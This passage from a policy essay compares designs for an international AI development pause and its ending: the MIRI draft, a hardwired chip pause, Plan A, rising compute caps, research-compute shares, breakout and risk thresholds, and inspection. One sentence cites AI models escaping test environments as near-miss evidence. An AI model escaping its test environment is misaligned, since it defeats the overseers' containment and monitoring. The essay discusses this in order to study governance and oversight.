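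Speed is an advantage if the council has to respond to a breakout within weeks. It is a weaker reason to exclude other states from decisions made years ahead, such as when the pause ends and what limits follow. For a country without a laboratory, a say over those limits would be worth more than the right to restart on the same day as everyone else.

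## Limiting the jump while keeping one date for all

Most objections to a common date concern letting everyone train at full scale on that date. Governments can keep the date and still limit the jump, either by keeping the overhang small during the pause or by controlling how fast laboratories use it afterwards. They have to decide about the overhang first, because most chips that companies buy in the first year of a pause will still work when it ends.

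### Keeping the stock small: the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement restricts training, chips and research together. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. The upper limit is well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the earlier estimate for OpenAI's fleet was about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The agreement's limit is low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

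On the first day of such a pause, a leading laboratory could train at about 2,000 times the scale the rules allow. Most of that gap would not cause a jump when the limit ended, because people would have been using models above the limit throughout the pause. The size of the jump would depend on how much effective compute had grown since developers trained those models.

The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a third of their peak speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 11 days and 10^24 in about three years. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand.

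*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues still insist on finding the old chips, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. If a census missed 2% of a world stock of 17 million H100 equivalents, 340,000 would remain outside the agreement.

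The research limits are the most controversial part of the draft. It bans research that would make general AI more capable, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, few enough for inspectors to watch through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Without these limits, methods would improve threefold a year, and the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink by the same factor. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2.

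If the research ban worked completely, only chips would accumulate. A laboratory that each year bought chips equal to 92% of its original stock would end a two-year pause with 2.8 times its original effective compute, or 25 times if methods also tripled in efficiency every year. The draft doesn't cap chip production, but in a longer pause the stock would grow more slowly as old chips wore out. At the same rate of purchases, if each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at 4.6 times its original size (0.92 × 5).

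Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments new powers over computers and researchers. They answer that an uncontrolled race could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Others may object that the draft keeps the chips, so a country that quit could restart quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might set that country back by a decade or more, but people would also lose much of today's AI.

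Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored development project. If governments allowed frontier training only in that project, lifting the restrictions would not set off a race between rival laboratories.

### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause in an October 2026 working paper. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories could make inference-only chips instead, and owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became plentiful.

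Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires but running a model does not. Some chips could have the structure and internal numbers of one approved model built in. Chips with a built-in model already exist, but they are a poor investment while new models appear every few months, a drawback that a pause would remove.

The plan relies on bottlenecks in the supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and one German company, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. Until replacements arrive, owners of old chips would have to register them and set them up in ways that make training difficult. Fithian expects most owners to comply, because businesses that hide expensive equipment from the tax authorities lose large deductions. He also thinks large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since training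 OpenAI's Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

That number would fall as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, two chips could do the work of 100,000. At half that rate of progress, it would take about 400. If progress slowed to 20% every two years, as in the earlier result for research with a tenth of the experimental compute, a secret project would still need about 40,000 chips. *Is a pause enforceable?* asks whether every agreement has a breakdown point, a run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. A ten-year pause that controlled only chips would probably reach that point, so it would need to limit research too.

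When the hardwired pause ended, laboratories would have few chips to train on. Even if chipmakers immediately returned to their old rate of sales, they would need about 13 months to replace the original stock. This shortage would slow everyone's restart without a separate rule. But the factories could have grown a lot during ten years of making inference-only chips. If they could switch back to training chips within months, they would supply them much faster than before the pause, and countries with their own factories would get them first. So an agreement would also need to limit production after the end date.

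The article's English version in Mint acknowledges that China and the United States may lack the patience for a long pause, that an incomplete census of old chips could undermine it, and that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolies. It suggests keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. Work there could keep engineers in practice, which would help laboratories restart more safely but also faster.

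### Plan A: more compute, slower methods

AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by AI Futures Project, lets companies keep building data centres and restrains algorithmic progress instead. A deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan dates the agreement to 2029, the pause at the level of top human experts to 2035 and the restart to 2040. Developers must publish new methods, and a joint body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

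The plan uses this approach instead of a complete halt for two reasons. It assumes that any treaty will eventually collapse, perhaps into a worse race than the one it stopped, so it aims to make progress on safety while the treaty lasts. It also aims to reduce the risk of secret projects overtaking the lawful frontier, which would be easier if that frontier stood still. Progress that comes mainly from compute is also easier to monitor, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

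The drawback is a very large overhang. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the stored compute to dry tinder and asks how bad it would be to make an intelligence explosion ten times faster. That speedup is plausible on the figures used here. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year during the five-year pause, it would grow 98-fold in total, and research would then run about ten times as fast under Gan's square-root assumption.

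The LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a second stockpile, made up of published methods that the Consortium has banned. A country that broke the deal could start using all of them almost immediately. As the 2030s went on, more companies and countries would also own enough compute for a dangerous project. Curt Tigges shares the worry about the overhang, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

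Thomas Larsen, one of the creators of AI Futures Project's plan, also warns that the plan's extra data centres would speed up AI research if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed them. The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres within easy reach of its rival, with China's in Canada and the United States' in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips to keep the other from seizing them.

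This threat may deter a country from breaking the deal, but it can't limit the jump in 2040, when using the stored chips becomes legal. The plan would then depend on the transparency rules and the ban on dangerous methods staying in force. If those rules also ended in 2040, laboratories could start using both stockpiles on the same day.

On the announcement's discussion page, one critic proposes a "Plan A*" that would heavily restrict the supply of compute, which would also slow improvement in methods. The critic thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another wants to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, but the plan's creators reply that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. A third commenter points out that if both governments secretly knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

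Plan A is the least suitable of these designs for a planner who mainly wants a small jump on a fixed date, because it deliberately enlarges the stock. The case for it depends on treaties being short-lived and secret projects being hard to stop.

### A common cap that rises on a schedule

A rising cap can spread out the use of whatever laboratories have built up by the end date. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 144-fold during a two-year pause. Suppose it keeps growing 12-fold a year afterwards, and the cap applies to effective compute and starts at the old maximum.

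Growth of 12-fold a year is about 23% a month, because 1.23^12 is about 12. If the cap also rises 23% a month, the gap never closes. A year after the pause ends, the cap is 12 times the old maximum, but laboratories could train at 12 × 144 = 1,728 times the old maximum, still 144 times the cap.

To close the gap in 24 months, the cap has to make up the original 144-fold gap and two more years of growth:

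1. Two years of growth multiply what laboratories could do by 12 × 12 = 144.
2. The cap must therefore rise by a factor of 144 × 144 = 20,736.
3. The monthly factor is 20,736^(1/24) = 1.513, an increase of about 51% a month.

| Months after the pause | What laboratories could do | Cap rising 23% a month | Cap rising 51% a month | Gap left under the faster cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 1 | 1 | 144 times |
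| 6 | 499 | 3.5 | 12 | 42 times |
| 12 | 1,728 | 12 | 144 | 12 times |
| 18 | 5,986 | 42 | 1,728 | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 20,736 | 144 | 20,736 | None |

Under the faster cap, laboratories make four years of ordinary progress in two. The slower cap keeps progress at its old pace, but ending the agreement then always causes a 144-fold jump, and anyone who breaks it gains that much at once. The next table gives other closing times.

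| Time to close the gap | Monthly rise in the cap | Growth compared with the pre-pause rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 86% | 3 times as fast |
| 24 months | 51% | 2 times as fast |
| 48 months | 36% | 1.5 times as fast |
| 120 months | 28% | 1.2 times as fast |

The shortest schedules may require too large an increase in compute from one generation to the next. A 24-month schedule for closing the gap raises the cap 12-fold every six months, roughly the time a new generation takes. If better methods supply their usual share of that growth, each generation uses about seven times as many FLOP as the last. If laboratories can't safely increase a run more than fivefold, the schedule should take about 33 months.

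A smaller build-up makes the schedule much easier. In the slower example from earlier, effective compute grew only 12-fold during the pause, or about 3.5-fold a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, a cap rising 23% a month closes the gap in 24 months, and progress never exceeds its old speed. Governments could get a similar result by limiting new chips after the end date. If the effective compute available to laboratories stopped growing altogether, the same cap would close even the full 144-fold gap in 24 months.

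The cap would probably be set in FLOP and would have to start below the old maximum to offset more efficient methods. In the 144-fold example, methods became nine times as efficient, so the cap would start at a ninth of the old maximum and rise about 38% a month. Further improvements in methods would supply the remaining growth.

A common cap also narrows the gap between laboratories, since a follower needs only enough chips to reach the cap. Under the 24-month schedule, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's capacity and equally good methods could match the leader's largest run for the first ten or eleven months. Many governments would consider that fair, but it also removes the lead that would give the leader time for extra safety work. Inspectors would therefore have to make sure that laboratories at the cap don't compete by skipping tests.

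### Limiting the share of compute for research

A limit on research compute restricts how many experiments a laboratory can do, which a cap on single runs does not. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how to set this limit so that development after the pause is no faster than it would have been without one.

Suppose a laboratory would have used 50% of its compute for capability research, and a 12-month pause delays its start. Compute doubles every six months, so the laboratory now has four times as much. If it uses 12.5% for capability research, it gets the same research compute as before:

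12.5% × 4 = 50% × 1

The laboratory's fleet keeps growing at the old rate, so the two amounts stay equal at every later stage. The laboratory also restarts with the same models it would have had, so it reaches every later milestone exactly 12 months late. Gan calls this the replay identity. In general, the permitted share is 50% divided by the growth in compute.

| Growth in compute during the pause | Share that replays the old path |
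|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 18% |
| 4 times | 12.5% |
| 6.3 times | 8% |
| 16 times | 3.1% |

The shares are based on the assumptions that compute resumes doubling every six months and that methods did not improve during the pause. If methods became nine times as efficient, a very cautious regulator would also divide the share by nine, but the result, about 0.3%, would be almost impossible to police.

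Laboratories could use the remaining compute for safety research or to serve customers. In one of Gan's policies, a laboratory puts all of it into safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the policy to work, but customers get no service for the first two years. Customers lose less under another policy, which relies on Gan's more optimistic central assumption. The laboratory spends 7.5 months learning about safety before it repeats the old path, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years.

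AI Futures Project has suggested reserving at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. That is a tenth of Gan's usual share, so capability research would resume at its old pace after a pause of about 20 months, in which compute grows tenfold. After a 24-month pause, it would run about 26% faster. AI Futures Project also gives an example of a time lag, which would require companies to use AI models at least nine months old for capability research. This would have no effect on the first day after a long pause, because the best models would already be older than that. Once the first new generation was finished, the lag would slow the feedback from AI doing AI research. AI Futures Project recommends choosing either the shares or the lag.

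ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a leading company that gave up much of its compute under a research limit would lose less of its lead than it might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. In Gan's equation, giving up three quarters of its compute halves a company's pace of progress.

This rule needs more accurate inspection after a longer pause. Suppose a laboratory reports that 12.5% of its compute is serving customers but uses it for research. After a one-year pause, when the permitted research share is also 12.5%, this doubles its research compute and makes progress 41% faster. After a two-year pause, when the permitted share is only 3.1%, the same deception makes progress more than twice as fast.

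### A threshold based on breakout time

Governments could limit how close anyone may get to dangerous AI, rather than limiting compute directly. Similarly, negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, the rule would set a minimum time that a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. That minimum has to exceed the response window, with a margin for error. For example, if the real time could be a third of the estimate, a planner who wants one year should require an estimate of three.

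Gan's formula shows why the limit can't be a fixed level of capability. If a pause begins at the start of the takeoff period, a breakout at that point would take 18 months to reach the end of the period. As compute keeps growing, the breakout time falls below 12 months after about ten and a half months of pause, even though nobody has trained a stronger model. To keep it above 12 months, each party's compute must stay below about 3.3 times its starting level. A country would stay below that limit for two years if its purchases stayed flat, but not if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

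If the breakout time becomes too short, governments can reduce the number of chips one party may hold or withdraw the strongest models. Both measures would be far easier to agree on before the pause than during a dispute. But withdrawing models helps little if anyone can download an equally strong one.

After the common date, every advance in permitted models would shorten the breakout time further. Governments could accept a shorter time as their inspectors learned to detect violations faster. For example, a rule might require the breakout time to be twice as long as governments need to detect and answer a breakout. If inspections cut the time needed from six months to three, the required breakout time would fall from 12 months to six, and governments could permit more capable models. The common date would then be the first step, and later increases in permitted capability would depend on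 how well inspections work.

Breakout time also differs between countries, because those with more research compute advance faster from the same model. A common limit would have to be strict enough for the country with the most compute, so every other country would face a stricter limit than its own capacity requires.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

AI Futures Project also suggests capping risk directly, perhaps at a 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Because the monthly risk from steps in capability rises with the speed of progress, the cap also limits how fast a laboratory can advance, and it covers gains from chips and methods together.

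A ceiling on risk that sounds strict can still allow a lot of danger. If each company is allowed a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, a company at that limit has an 11% chance of causing one within a year. If five companies are at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is about 45%. An international agreement would need a ceiling for all companies together, and its parties would have to decide how to divide it.

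Gan shows how a ceiling on risk can conflict with a promise to end the pause on time. In the scenario, the most capable model would have 57 times the permitted risk if nobody had done safety research. Researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, even if they used all the laboratory's compute. If no milestone may be more than 12 months late, the laboratory has 30 months for the whole takeoff period. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline, and governments have to give up one of them.

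Assessors also cannot reliably measure the risk. A year without a catastrophe would be 89% likely if the risk were 1% a month, and still about 30% likely if it were 10% a month. Assessors would have to rely on their own interpretation of near misses, such as models escaping test environments. A ceiling is therefore better used to stop a particular training run that looks dangerous than as the only control on a restart.

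### What inspectors would have to see

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide verification into checking where chips are, who has access to them and what they are used for. They study American export controls, but think the methods they describe could also help monitor an international agreement and could be ready in about a year. An inspector can check location by visiting a site, but checking use is harder because it may require access to customers' data or a laboratory's code.

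| Measure | What inspectors must see | How it fails | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Chip locations, medium and large runs, researchers' work | Hidden chips or secret research | A small permitted model is unusually strong for its size |
| Hardwired pause | Chip designs, factory output, a register of old chips | Owners keep old chips, or engineers find a way to train on new ones | Retired chips are missing from the register |
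| Plan A | Declared compute, published methods, methods in use | A country combines banned methods with its stored compute | A laboratory's efficiency rises without a published explanation |
| Rising cap | Chips and running time, and whether a run continues from an earlier one | Better methods, or one large run split into several | Models at the cap improve faster than the schedule predicts |
| Research share | The purpose of each computing job and who ordered it | Companies label research as safety work or customer service | A few new customers account for a surge in use |
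| Breakout time | Total chips, the best available models and methods | The estimate is too long | An authorised test team reaches a milestone early |
| Risk ceiling | Unreleased models, safety tests, incident reports | Assessors miss a danger or give in to pressure | Estimates stay just below the limit while incidents increase |

A rising cap works well with a limit on research compute, which also covers experiments. Both need a reliable count of chips, so governments need that count during the pause, even if they don't try to keep the number of chips small.

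They also need to agree in advance on what happens when one of the warning signs appears. One option is to freeze the cap for everyone while inspectors investigate. This keeps the rules equal, but a country that is behind could use false alarms to delay its rivals. The treaty could therefore end each freeze after 60 days unless inspectors confirm a problem.

The treaty must also specify what happens if governments can't agree on the next step. Those that want a fast restart can refuse to negotiate if the cap would then disappear, and those that want to delay can refuse if it would stay where it is. If the original treaty sets a schedule that continues unless the parties agree to change it, neither side has this advantage, and laboratories would know years ahead how large a run they may start on the first day.
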